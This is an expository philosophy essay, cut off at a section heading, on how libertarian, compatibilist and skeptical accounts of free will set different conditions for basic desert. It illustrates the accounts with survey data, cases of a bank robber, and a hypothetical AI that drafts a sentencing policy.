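# Weighing claims of desert when people disagree about free will

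## Desert, free will and why they divide people

In moral philosophy, desert is what a person merits, good or bad, because of what they did or are. People often say, for example, that a student who wrote an excellent paper deserves a high grade, that a cruel employer deserves contempt, or that a nurse deserves better pay. Free will is the control over action that moral responsibility requires, whatever that control turns out to be. The two subjects are connected because it seems unfair to blame or praise people for things that were not up to them. Philosophers have argued for about two thousand years over what makes an action up to someone, without settling the question.

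Suppose Jeremy robs a bank. He planned the robbery because he wanted the money, and nobody forced him. Suppose also that a scientist works for years on a vaccine, succeeds and wins a large prize. Many people would say that Jeremy deserves prison and the scientist deserves her prize, but they may agree on little else about the two cases. One thinks Jeremy deserves prison because he himself, and nothing before him, settled that the robbery would happen. Another thinks it is enough that Jeremy understood what he was doing and could weigh the reasons against it. Someone else thinks that nobody deserves anything in the deepest sense, but would still imprison Jeremy to protect the bank's staff.

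### The parts of a desert claim

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a typical desert claim has three parts: a deserver, the thing deserved (also called the desert), and a desert base, which is the feature that makes the deserver deserve it. Jeremy is a deserver, a prison term is his desert, and having robbed the bank is the base. Similarly, the scientist is a deserver, the prize is her desert, and having made the vaccine is the base.

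Most of the trouble with claims of desert comes from their base, meaning whatever makes a person deserving. Suppose an employee works hard, is loyal to the firm and has a sick family to support. Everyone in the office may agree that he deserves a raise while disagreeing about whether he deserves it for his work, his loyalty or his need. The disagreement stays hidden until one of the three no longer applies, for example when the family recovers.

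Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on an institution's rules. If the rules give a prize to whoever publishes first, that person is entitled to it, even if a rival did better work and deserved it more. A person can also deserve something without being entitled to it. If an athlete trains for years and the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute, it makes sense to say that she deserved a chance to compete, even though no rule promised her one.

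The dispute over free will concerns only the blame, praise, punishment and reward that people deserve for what they did as responsible agents. People can deserve other things without being responsible for the basis of their desert. Diners who fall ill because a restaurant served them spoiled food deserve compensation, though they weren't responsible for their illness, and a person who suffers a gross insult deserves an apology. These cases are counterexamples to the view, which some philosophers have held, that people can deserve something only on a basis for which they are responsible.

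### Basic desert

Suppose that a prison term would stop Jeremy from robbing a second bank and deter a few other would-be robbers. Those benefits are reasons to imprison him, but not reasons to think he deserves it. Imprisoning an innocent man whom everybody believed guilty might have the same benefits, and hardly anyone would say that he therefore deserved prison.

Philosophers mark off the kind of desert that owes nothing to such benefits by calling it basic. The usual definition comes from Derk Pereboom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes it in full. A person who does wrong has basic desert of blame if she deserves it "just because she has performed the action", given that she understood its moral status. Praise for exemplary acts works in the same way. The definition excludes desert that exists merely because blaming or praising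 has good consequences, or merely because people have agreed, or would agree, to a system of blame and praise. (Joel Feinberg, whose work from 1970 shaped the modern literature on desert, also used the word "basic", but for something else: attitudes such as approval, as opposed to the grades and prizes that express them. Pereboom's sense is the one at stake in arguments about free will.)

The definition is abstract, and some specialists have complained that they do not know what "desert" means in this debate. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, try to make it concrete with a thought experiment. An all-knowing judge in an afterlife, who need not have created the people being judged, can treat them better or worse according to what they did while alive. By then punishment cannot deter or reform anyone, and reward cannot encourage anyone.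 Anyone who thinks it could still be appropriate for the judge to treat Jeremy even slightly worse than the scientist, because of the robbery and the vaccine, believes in basic desert. The thought experiment requires people to put aside their views about actual gods and afterlives, which not everyone will manage, but it does rule out deterrence as a reason to punish. It also covers reward, so it applies to the scientist as much as to Jeremy.

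Basic desert does not by itself settle what anyone should do, so people who agree about whether Jeremy deserves prison can disagree about whether he should go there, and vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), a wrongdoer's desert of blame is a strong reason to blame him, but other considerations can outweigh it, and it might be best, all things considered, to forgive. Someone can consistently hold that Jeremy deserves prison and want the court to let him go, perhaps because his children need him. Someone can also consistently deny that he deserves prison and want him there because he is dangerous.

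### Determinism and the three positions

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, already guaranteed that Jeremy would rob the bank.

People often confuse determinism with fatalism and with predictability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates it from both. Fatalism is the belief that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism doesn't imply this, since Jeremy's wants and plans can be among the causes of the robbery, and with different wants he might have stayed at home. Determinism also doesn't mean that anyone could predict the robbery. In chaotic systems, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so a fully deterministic world could still be unpredictable to everyone living in it.

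Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether determinism is true, and even about whether anyone could find out. Many think the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics counts against determinism, but other interpretations are deterministic. Some philosophers also suspect that chance among particles would make no practical difference to events as large as a decision. There are three main positions on what determinism would mean for free will.

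Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, holds that we have free will and that we could not have it if determinism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes a familiar picture in which a person who acts freely has several alternatives open to her, determines which of them she pursues, and is an ultimate source of what she does. We can call this power undetermined control, meaning that the agent is the source of a choice that prior causes did not settle. A libertarian who says that Jeremy deserves prison typically means, among other things, that he could have walked past the bank even with exactly the same past.

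The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines compatibilism as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism, and compatibilists usually extend the thesis to moral responsibility. A compatibilist need not take a position on whether determinism is true. Many compatibilists think the control that matters is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Jeremy had that capacity when he committed the robbery. He knew that robbery is wrong and that it would terrify the tellers, and he was able to take such things into account.

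Free will skepticism is the view that nobody has the control that basic desert requires or, in a more cautious version, that we lack good reason to think anyone has it. Skeptics used to rest their case on determinism, but most now think that chance would not give us the required control either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a skeptic can still demand that Jeremy explain himself and apologise, and can support sanctions that restrain or reform offenders or deter others. She can also admire the scientist's work and favour prizes because they encourage research, but she denies that the scientist deserves a prize just for having done the work.

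Libertarians and many skeptics both accept incompatibilism, the view that free will and moral responsibility cannot exist if determinism is true. They disagree about whether we have free will.

Caruso and Morris argue that the three camps mostly share a meaning of "responsible" and so are not talking past one another. They quote a compatibilist, Susan Wolf, and a libertarian, Randolph Clarke, who both say the dispute is about whether resentment, blame and similar responses are properly justified. They also argue that if responsibility were only a matter of useful consequences, everyone could agree that determined people have it, and the dispute would have ended long ago. That seems right as far as it goes, but Caruso and Morris also discuss influential writers, including Daniel Dennett, who defend free will but separate it from basic desert, so people who believe in free will do not always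 believe in basic desert.

### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed philosophers in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Those invited were the regular faculty of philosophy departments in six mainly English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. A 2009 survey of a smaller group of mostly high-ranking departments also included the free will question, so readers can compare the two years for a similar group of departments.

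| Accepts or leans toward | All respondents, 2020 | Selected departments, 2009 | Selected departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Other | 11.4% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

(The first column leaves out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer, and it lets respondents endorse more than one view. The other two columns count skipped and combined answers as "other", so small differences between the first column and the rest mean little.)

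A clear majority of respondents favoured compatibilism, and the results changed little over eleven years. Three in ten took one of the other two positions, which is far too many to dismiss either. The low response rate is a reason for some caution. Weighting the answers by respondents' gender and field of specialisation shifts each position by half a point or less, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

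The libertarian share depends a good deal on who answers. It is about six points higher among all respondents than in the selected departments, where theists are less common, and across the survey libertarianism correlates with belief in God (0.45). Only 19% of respondents were theists, so libertarianism might be much more common in a more religious population, but a poll of philosophers can't show whether it is. The poll also can't show which view is true unless philosophers' opinions tend to converge on the truth, and nobody has shown that they do.

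The survey's wording creates a further difficulty for questions about desert. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* gives the question as "Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?", which does not mention desert. A compatibilist who thinks that Jeremy deserves to suffer for the robbery would choose the same answer as a compatibilist who rejects that idea entirely. A cautious skeptic, who says only that we lack good reason to believe in free will, has no obvious answer to choose. So it would be a mistake to read the 59% as the share of philosophers who believe in basic desert.

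### One verdict, different hidden facts

A world model is the picture of what exists and what causes what that a person or an AI uses to predict and evaluate. A latent variable is something in that picture that its user infers rather than observes directly. For example, a modern doctor who sees a feverish patient infers an infection. A medieval physician would have inferred an imbalance of the four humours. Both might have ordered the patient to bed, but the medieval physician's reason would have depended on something that does not exist.

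Free will is a latent variable in this sense. The tellers saw Jeremy with a bag and a note, and the police later heard his account of himself, but nobody saw his control over his action. People infer from such evidence whatever kinds of control their world model includes. Some kinds are easier to test for than others. We can ask whether Jeremy would have turned back if he had seen a patrol car, and the answer tells us something about how he responds to reasons. It is much harder to say what observation would show that prior causes had not settled his choice.

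Suppose that Ruth and Omar live in Jeremy's town and both say that he deserves prison. Ruth is a libertarian, and her verdict depends on Jeremy's having had undetermined control. Omar is a compatibilist, and his depends on Jeremy's having been responsive to reasons. Ordinarily, no one would notice the difference. But if physicists established tomorrow that determinism is true, Omar could keep both his verdict and his account of what it depends on, while Ruth would have to give up one or the other. She would face the same choice about the scientist's prize if she thinks that credit also requires undetermined control.

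Suppose the town asks an AI to help draft a sentencing policy that takes proper account of what all its residents care about. The AI's world model might include reasons-responsiveness but not undetermined control, because the AI has concluded that undetermined control doesn't exist. It could discard Ruth's claim as resting on a mistake, but then her view would get no weight on a question where she and Omar reached the same answer. It could count her verdict as a second vote for the same proposition as Omar's, but then it would give weight to a claim whose condition it believes nobody meets. About a fifth of professional philosophers would say the AI is wrong about undetermined control, and they could be right. There may also be a third neighbour, a skeptic, who wants Jeremy in prison for everybody's safety, and whose support for the sentence is therefore no evidence that Jeremy deserves it.

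Weighing these claims together has to start with stating exactly what each account of free will requires before anyone deserves anything. The next step is to measure what people's verdicts rest on, because Ruth may be mistaken about the basis of her own, and most people have never adopted an account of free will. Experiments can also test whether changing people's beliefs about free will changes verdicts like hers. With that evidence, it makes sense to ask how to compare claims made by people who disagree about what exists, and then to apply the answer to cases of punishment like Jeremy's and cases of credit, praise and reward like the scientist's. The last step is to check how a language model, an AI system that produces text, judges desert when asked.

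## What each account of free will requires before anyone deserves anything

Libertarians, compatibilists and skeptics can all complete the sentence "Jeremy deserves prison for the robbery only if...". They agree on part of the ending, namely that he understood that robbery is wrong. They disagree about what control he needed, and to compare their answers we have to state each one precisely enough to check it against a case. (Several compatibilists wrote about moral responsibility in general and said little about desert. It takes an extra step to read their conditions as conditions for basic desert, and some compatibilists would refuse to take it.)

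### The consequence argument

Libertarians require that Jeremy's decision to rob the bank, or some earlier choice that helped make him a man who would rob it, could have gone differently given exactly the same past and laws of nature. The main argument for this strict condition is the consequence argument. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events that took place before we were born. We have no say over those events or laws, so we have no say over what follows from them, including our own actions.

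The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, worked this out for a judge who could save a criminal from execution by raising his hand at a certain time. Nobody had tied the judge up, drugged him or put him under pressure. He thought the matter over calmly and kept his hand down. Let P0 be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge's birth, L all the laws of physics together, and P a complete description of the world at the moment when he kept his hand down. To be able to "render a proposition false" is to be able to do something that would guarantee its falsehood. The argument has six premises:

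1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together entail P. (This follows from the definition of determinism.)
2. If the judge had raised his hand, P would have been false. (A raised hand is a difference in the state of the world.)
3. If so, then if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P0 and L together entail P, then he could have rendered the combination of P0 and L false. (Anything that guarantees the falsehood of P also guarantees the falsehood of whatever entails P.)
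5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered L false. (P0 is a truth about the time before his birth, so it was out of his reach.)
6. He could not have rendered L false. (If a physicist could build a machine that sends protons faster than light, then it is not a law that nothing travels faster than light, even if she never builds the machine.)

So if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand. The same reasoning applies to anything anyone failed to do, including Jeremy's failure to walk past the bank.

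In the best-known reply, David Lewis pointed out that "could have rendered false" is ambiguous. If determinism is true and the judge had raised his hand, then the past or the laws would have been at least slightly different. It doesn't follow that he would have caused them to be different, which would be an incredible power. Lewis thought compatibilists need only the weaker claim that the judge was able to do something he would have done only if the past or the laws had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) concludes that Lewis's reply shows that compatibilists are not committed to anything absurd. It also grants that incompatibilists have a point, because it is hard to believe that anyone has even the weaker ability.

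Van Inwagen later gave a more formal version, which turned out to have a hole in it. Let Np mean "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true", and let H describe the world in the distant past. The argument uses a rule called Beta, by which Np and N(p → q) together yield Nq:

- If determinism is true, H and L necessarily imply P. Nobody has a choice about a necessary truth, so N(H → (L → P)).
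- NH, because nobody has a choice about the distant past. By Beta, N(L → P).
- NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws. By Beta, NP.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta can lead from truths to a falsehood. In their example, somebody could have tossed a fair coin, but nobody did. Nobody had a choice about the coin not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. Beta then lets us infer that nobody had a choice about the coin landing on neither side. But somebody did have that choice, because tossing the coin would have made it land on one side or the other.

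Van Inwagen accepted the point and redefined N, so that Np now requires that nobody could have done anything after which p *might* have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, since a toss might have produced heads. According to *How to Make Beta Better*, much of the debate about the argument has been about whether Beta is valid. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* accepts that the usual repair makes the argument valid, but objects that it makes both premises more demanding, and therefore easier to deny, when strengthening one is enough. So the logic seems to be repairable, and the remaining dispute is about the premises. *van Inwagen on Free Will* objects that van Inwagen's evidence for a crucial premise supports equally well weaker premises that compatibilists could accept.

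### Libertarian conditions

Even if the consequence argument succeeds, it shows only that determinism would rule out free will. If a random, undetermined event in Jeremy's brain had made him rob the bank, hardly anyone would think he deserved prison for it. Libertarians therefore need to explain what desert requires besides indeterminism.

In *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*, Robert Kane (2021) requires indeterminism only in what he calls self-forming actions, the difficult choices by which people make themselves who they are. Other actions can follow from the character those choices produced. Jeremy could therefore deserve prison even if his character made the robbery inevitable that morning, as long as some of his own undetermined choices had helped form that character.

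Kane gives the example of John, who is thinking of stealing from a church poor box. John badly needs the money, but he knows it goes to people who may need it as much as he does. His reasons incline him towards stealing without settling the matter, and he tries to choose it in spite of his conscience. Kane suggests that this kind of conflict stirs up indeterminacy in the brain, so that John's effort may succeed or fail. If it succeeds, John has done what he was trying to do, for his own reasons, and Kane holds him responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kane also requires that the choice not result from coercion or compulsion.

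The usual objection is that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck. Van Inwagen imagined that God repeatedly rolls history back to just before John makes an undetermined decision about whether to steal, then lets it run again. John steals in some replays and not in others. Everything about him before the decision is the same each time, so nothing about him seems to explain the difference, and it is hard to see how he could deserve punishment for stealing.

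Kane has compared such a choice to a man's attempt to smash a glass tabletop. It may be undetermined whether the glass will break, but if it does, the man broke it and can't blame chance. In 2021 Kane also denied that a replay could end with John deciding *not* to steal at that moment. If the effort to choose stealing fails, John hasn't decided yet and goes on thinking.

The 2021 reply moves the luck without removing it. On some replays John steals and on others he is still thinking, and nothing earlier explains the difference. Kane concedes a "residual arbitrariness" and says that a self-forming choice is partly an experiment that only later events can justify. The comparison with the tabletop is also incomplete. We blame the man for the broken glass because he struck it freely, so John's effort must have been free too, and it is hard to say what could have made a person's first efforts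 free. Kane and Alfred Mele answer that responsibility starts small. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even if there was some chance that he would snatch it, and his responsibility grows as his choices shape the person who makes the later ones.

Philosophers usually call Kane's account event-causal, since it explains a free choice by events such as the agent's efforts and his recognition of reasons. Kane now rejects the label because mental events can cause a movement that isn't an action. A mountaineer might realise that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought might so unnerve him that he loses his grip. For Kane, the agent must also guide the process by which his reasons produce the action.

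Timothy O'Connor's agent-causal account, in *Persons and Causes* (2000), requires that Jeremy himself cause his intention to rob the bank. No event in him, including his desire for money, causes the intention, and nothing causes him to produce it. He still acts for a reason if he wanted the money, believed that robbing the bank would get it for him, and formed an intention to rob the bank in order to satisfy that desire.

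O'Connor's account faces the luck objection as well. Given exactly the same past, Jeremy might have caused an intention to go home instead, and again nothing earlier explains the difference. Defenders of agent causation reply that this isn't luck, because exercising free will just is causing one intention and not another. It is debatable whether this answers the objection or only restates the account. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from outcomes everyone would recognise as random. Van Inwagen believes that we have free will but also thinks it is a mystery.

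Both conditions are very hard to check. They require indeterminism in particular places in the brain, generally around the time of a choice, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, our current understanding of the brain gives little evidence either way. Kane cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who said only that we cannot rule out the idea that chaotic processes in the brain amplify tiny quantum fluctuations. So if Ruth sat on Jeremy's jury, she could check that nobody had coerced him and that he was not acting under a compulsion, but she would have to presume that his choice was undetermined.

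### Compatibilist conditions

The consequence argument threatens desert only if deserving blame requires having been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked that assumption in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In a version of his example, a man called Black wants Jeremy to rob the bank and has secretly put a device in Jeremy's brain that will make him decide to do it if he is about to decide against it. Jeremy makes the decision on his own, so the device does nothing. He could not have avoided deciding to rob the bank, but he seems just as much to blame as he would have been without the device.

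The device in this example needs some advance sign of what Jeremy will decide. If the sign guarantees his decision, something determined the decision before he made it, and a libertarian can deny that Jeremy was to blame. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, he could have decided otherwise after all. Frankfurt's defenders have designed cases that need no such sign, and philosophers still dispute whether these cases work. Some incompatibilists, including Pereboom, agree with Frankfurt that desert does not require alternatives, but think determinism still rules out desert, because it prevents us from being the sources of our actions.

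Frankfurt's own account of free action, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), relies on people having desires about their desires. He described two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict could be responsible for taking the drug even though he could not refrain. In Jeremy's case, the account requires that he wanted to act on the desire that led him to rob the bank.

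This condition may excuse too many people, since plenty of ordinary wrongdoers dislike the desires they give in to. It may also excuse too few, because it applies no matter where a person's desires come from. If neuroscientists had implanted both Jeremy's greed and his approval of it, he would still meet the condition. Frankfurt accepted this result because he thought circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

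John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), give the most detailed account of reasons-responsiveness. They call the process that produced an action its mechanism, and ask what the same mechanism would do if the agent had different reasons. Jeremy's mechanism was ordinary deliberation. For him to be responsible, it must be *receptive* to reasons, which means that he would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in an intelligible pattern. If he could see that a five-year sentence was a reason not to rob the bank, but not that a ten-year sentence was one, something would be wrong with his receptivity.

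The mechanism must also be *reactive*, meaning that it can lead him to act on the reasons he recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require much less here. There need only be one possible situation in which Jeremy has sufficient reason not to rob the bank and refrains for that reason. He meets this condition if he would have gone home because a patrol car was outside. They think one situation is enough because a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Mele's counterexample is a man so afraid of leaving his house that he would go out only if it were on fire. The man does react to one reason, but he hardly seems to have control over staying at home the rest of the time. One could reply that panic about a fire is a different mechanism, but then a lot depends on how we tell mechanisms apart.

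Fischer and Ravizza add a condition about the agent's history. He must have made the mechanism his own by taking responsibility for it. People normally do this as they grow up and learn that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the results. If neuroscientists altered a man's way of thinking this morning, he has not had the chance to take responsibility for the new one.

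In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson started from what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show. If a man treads on your hand, you will probably stop resenting it when you learn that somebody pushed him, since he showed you no ill will. You may also give up resentment because the person is a small child or is severely psychotic, and so cannot take part in ordinary adult relationships. Strawson argued that determinism gives us neither reason to stop resenting people in general, because it does not imply that nobody ever shows ill will or that everybody is incapable of ordinary relationships. On his account, Jeremy is a proper target of resentment if the robbery showed disregard for the tellers and nothing about his condition exempts him.

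Strawson also doubted that human beings could give up these attitudes, though that would not show that anyone deserves them. Our attitudes can also conflict. Strawson thought an exceptionally unfortunate upbringing may exempt a person, and Gary Watson later considered a real example. In 1978 Robert Harris, who had suffered terrible abuse as a child, murdered two teenage boys in California after taking their car for use in a bank robbery. Watson found that he was still horrified by the murders after learning about Harris's childhood, but he also felt sympathy and had the uncomfortable thought that he might have turned out the same way. It is unclear what Strawson's account implies about someone we respond to in both ways at once.

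### Skeptical conditions

Galen Strawson, who is P. F. Strawson's son, argues that nobody could possibly meet the condition for true moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument in ten steps. Applied to Jeremy and slightly shortened, it goes as follows:

1. Jeremy robbed the bank for a reason, and what people do for a reason depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
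2. So to be truly responsible for the robbery, he must be truly responsible for how he is, at least in some respects.
3. For that, he must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. He could make such a choice only if he already had some principles of choice, such as preferences, values and ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, he must be truly responsible for having those principles, so he must have chosen them too.
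6. He could choose them only in the light of still earlier principles, which he must also have chosen, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Determinism is not a premise of the argument, which would work equally well if every choice involved some chance. The lawyer Clarence Darrow used a simpler version in Chicago in 1924, when he defended two wealthy young murderers and told the court that one of them "did not make himself".

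The second step is the most vulnerable. Mele and Randolph Clarke both deny that an action can be up to Jeremy only if his mental make-up is also up to him. Strawson's defenders answer that it is very odd to hold someone responsible for an action when nothing that contributed to it was up to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that people do make themselves in the ordinary way they make gardens and boats, though they make none of these from scratch. Strawson, however, defines responsibility in an exceptionally demanding way, as the kind that could make it just to punish some people with eternal torment in hell and reward others with eternal bliss in heaven. Deserving four years in prison, as Jeremy may, might reasonably require less.

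Pereboom relies on a series of cases in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. In every case Plum meets the leading compatibilist conditions, such as responding to reasons and endorsing the desires he acts on.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, which guarantees that he will decide to kill White.
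2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, and the programming guarantees the same decision in his current circumstances.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist, with the same result.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature guarantee the decision.

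Pereboom claims that Plum does not deserve blame in the button case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ enough for him to deserve it in one but not the other. If both claims are true, Plum does not deserve blame in the ordinary deterministic case either. Pereboom thinks this is because factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases.

Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. The obvious candidate is that other people control Plum or mould him on purpose in the earlier cases. But philosophers have constructed manipulation cases that involve no outside agents. Whenever a compatibilist names a condition that a manipulated agent fails to meet, the incompatibilist can try to rewrite the case so that the agent meets it.

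Michael McKenna gives what he calls a hard-line reply. He grants that there is no relevant difference between the cases, but he starts from the ordinary one. Someone undecided about compatibilism should not assume that Plum is blameless in that case, since that is what the two sides disagree about. If the cases are alike, this person should be equally undecided about the button case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a related example of Mele's, in which a goddess creates a man called Ernie so that he will perform a certain action thirty years later. If Ernie's origins make no difference to his freedom, we could reason from an ordinary man's freedom to Ernie's as easily as the other way round.

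McKenna's reply shows at most that the argument ends in a stalemate, because it gives no independent reason to think that Plum is to blame. It also requires the hard-liner to accept that a man might deserve to suffer for a decision that strangers produced with a button. Pereboom has to persuade people that their reaction to the button case is more trustworthy than their reaction to ordinary wrongdoers.

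Pereboom rejects libertarian accounts too. He agrees with libertarians such as O'Connor that agent causation would give us the control basic desert requires, but he thinks the evidence is against its existence.

Neil Levy bases his argument for the skeptical conclusion on luck. Some luck lies in a person's make-up, such as an inherited temper, and some lies in the circumstances around a choice, such as a passing mood or what happens to come to mind. Levy argues that every morally significant action is subject to at least one of these kinds of luck, and that either kind rules out responsibility. A compatibilist might answer that Jeremy has taken responsibility for his temper by working on it over the years. But whether he worked on it would also have depended on his make-up and circumstances, and in Levy's words "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". This extends the luck objection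 from libertarians to compatibilists. It also sets a high standard for control, since it requires people to be responsible for things that no one fully controls.

### Giving up only part of basic desert

Some philosophers keep desert but don't treat it as basic. Daniel Dennett has argued since *Elbow Room* (1984) that the control worth wanting is the kind normal adults acquire as they grow up, including foresight, self-restraint and the ability to learn from mistakes. In his view, society has good reasons to hold such people to its rules, and those who want the freedoms of a competent adult have to accept the penalties too. He has compared deserved punishment to a penalty in sport. A player who commits a foul deserves the penalty, but only because the game is worth playing and needs rules. On this account, Jeremy can deserve anything only if he was competent enough for society to hold him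 to rules that it has good reason to keep.

Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), thinks that our ordinary ideas about responsibility contain libertarian elements that we should give up. He would keep the practice of praise and blame, because it helps people become better at recognising and responding to moral considerations. Jeremy deserves blame for the robbery if he did wrong and was able, in his circumstances, to recognise and respond to the moral considerations against it, whether or not blaming him would do any good. This still isn't basic desert, because Vargas justifies the whole practice by its effects. If praise and blame no longer improved anyone's moral capacities, he would lose his reason for saying that people deserve them.

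Vicens (2022), in *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too*, proposes that people can basically deserve something even if they lack free will. On her definition, a person basically deserves a response when it is fitting because of the person and the act alone. This excludes good consequences and agreements, as Pereboom's definition does, and also facts about the relationship between the people involved. For example, if a wife who constantly makes the couple late criticises her husband for doing so once, her criticism may be out of place, but that doesn't affect what he deserves.

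Vicens argues that protest can meet this standard. If someone's behaviour reveals a deep contempt for people of a certain ethnicity, it is fitting to take a stand against it, even if he could not control the contempt and the protest will achieve nothing. Such protest has symbolic value. Vicens borrows an example from Robert Adams about the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who gave the Nazi salute to protect his part in a conspiracy. Refusing would have been dangerous and ineffective, but Adams thinks it would still have been admirable. Vicens also adapts Caruso and Morris's example of an all-knowing judge, who could condemn people's evil actions after their deaths and then reform everyone without punishing anybody. But she agrees with skeptics that, without free will, people never deserve treatment intended to make them suffer in return for what they did.

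One of the article's reviewers asked whether this was a minor clarification that no one would mind conceding. The difference is real, because Pereboom justifies protest by the protection, reconciliation and moral improvement it may bring, while Vicens thinks protest can be fitting without any of them. But it has little effect on Jeremy's sentence. On Vicens's view, the tellers could rightly condemn what he did to them, and he would deserve to hear it, but he would not deserve prison.

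### Four robbers

We can now apply these conditions to four men who each rob a bank, and who all know that robbery is against the law.

- The ordinary robber is Jeremy. He wanted the money, approved of acting on that desire, and would have gone home if he had seen a patrol car.
- The addicted robber needed money for a drug. He hated his craving, and it was so strong that nothing would have stopped him, not even a police officer at the door. (Many real addicts do respond to incentives, so this case is deliberately extreme.)
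- Neuroscientists pressed a button that morning which made the manipulated robber's reasoning strongly egoistic and guaranteed that he would decide on the robbery. He approved of his desire for the money and would have gone home if he had seen a patrol car.
- The deprived robber grew up with violence and neglect and learned to care very little about other people's fear. He too approved of his desire and would have gone home if he had seen a patrol car.

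| Condition for deserving punishment (or, for Vicens, protest) | Ordinary | Addicted | Manipulated | Deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane: undetermined choices of his own lie behind the act | Yes, if there were such choices | No | No | Yes, if his upbringing left room for such choices |
| O'Connor: he himself caused the intention, and nothing determined it | Yes, if he did | No | No | Yes, if his upbringing influenced the choice without settling it |
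| Frankfurt: he wanted to act on the desire that moved him | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fischer and Ravizza: his own mechanism responded to reasons | Yes | No | No, the mechanism was not his own | Yes, if he can recognise enough moral reasons |
| P. F. Strawson: he showed ill will and nothing exempts him | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Galen Strawson: he chose the principles behind all his choices | No | No | No | No |
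| Pereboom: he was the source of the act, as an agent-cause would be | No | No | No | No |
| Levy: neither his make-up nor his circumstances were a matter of luck | No | No | No | No |
| Dennett (not basic): he was competent to live by justified rules | Yes | No | Probably not, since others controlled him | Yes, if he was competent |
| Vargas (not basic): he could respond to moral considerations in his circumstances | Yes | No | Yes, if the button left that capacity intact | Perhaps to a lesser degree |
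| Vicens: the act revealed something deep about him | Yes | No | Only if the egoism had become part of him | Yes |

(Many of the entries apply an account to a case that its author did not discuss, so a defender of the account might dispute some of them.)

The accounts agree that the addicted robber does not deserve punishment for the robbery, but for different reasons, and their agreement depends on the details of the case. If he had been glad of his addiction, he would have met Frankfurt's condition. If a police officer at the door would have stopped him, he would have shown the minimal reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require. Both libertarians and compatibilists could also blame him for something he did earlier, such as trying the drug when he could still refuse it. The skeptics' answer does not depend on compulsion, since they give the same answer about Jeremy.

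Compatibilists disagree about the manipulated robber. Ruth, a libertarian, can say that he doesn't deserve prison, because the button settled what he would do. Omar has a harder time, because so far he has asked only whether people respond to reasons, and the manipulated robber responded to them about as well as Jeremy did. If Omar says that the man deserves prison, he is taking McKenna's hard line. If he says that the man doesn't, he has to explain why a button excuses people when ordinary causes don't, perhaps by adding a condition about history like Fischer and Ravizza's.

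The deprived robber resembles real defendants far more closely than the manipulated one does, but the accounts give the least definite answers about him. For Kane and O'Connor, what he deserves depends on whether his upbringing settled his choices or only made some more likely, and nobody knows how to find that out. For Fischer and Ravizza and for Vargas, it depends on which moral considerations he can recognise and act on, which a psychologist could at least partly test. Ruth and Omar might therefore agree on every observable fact about his childhood and the robbery and still disagree about whether he deserves prison.

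## Measuring which account people's judgments rest on

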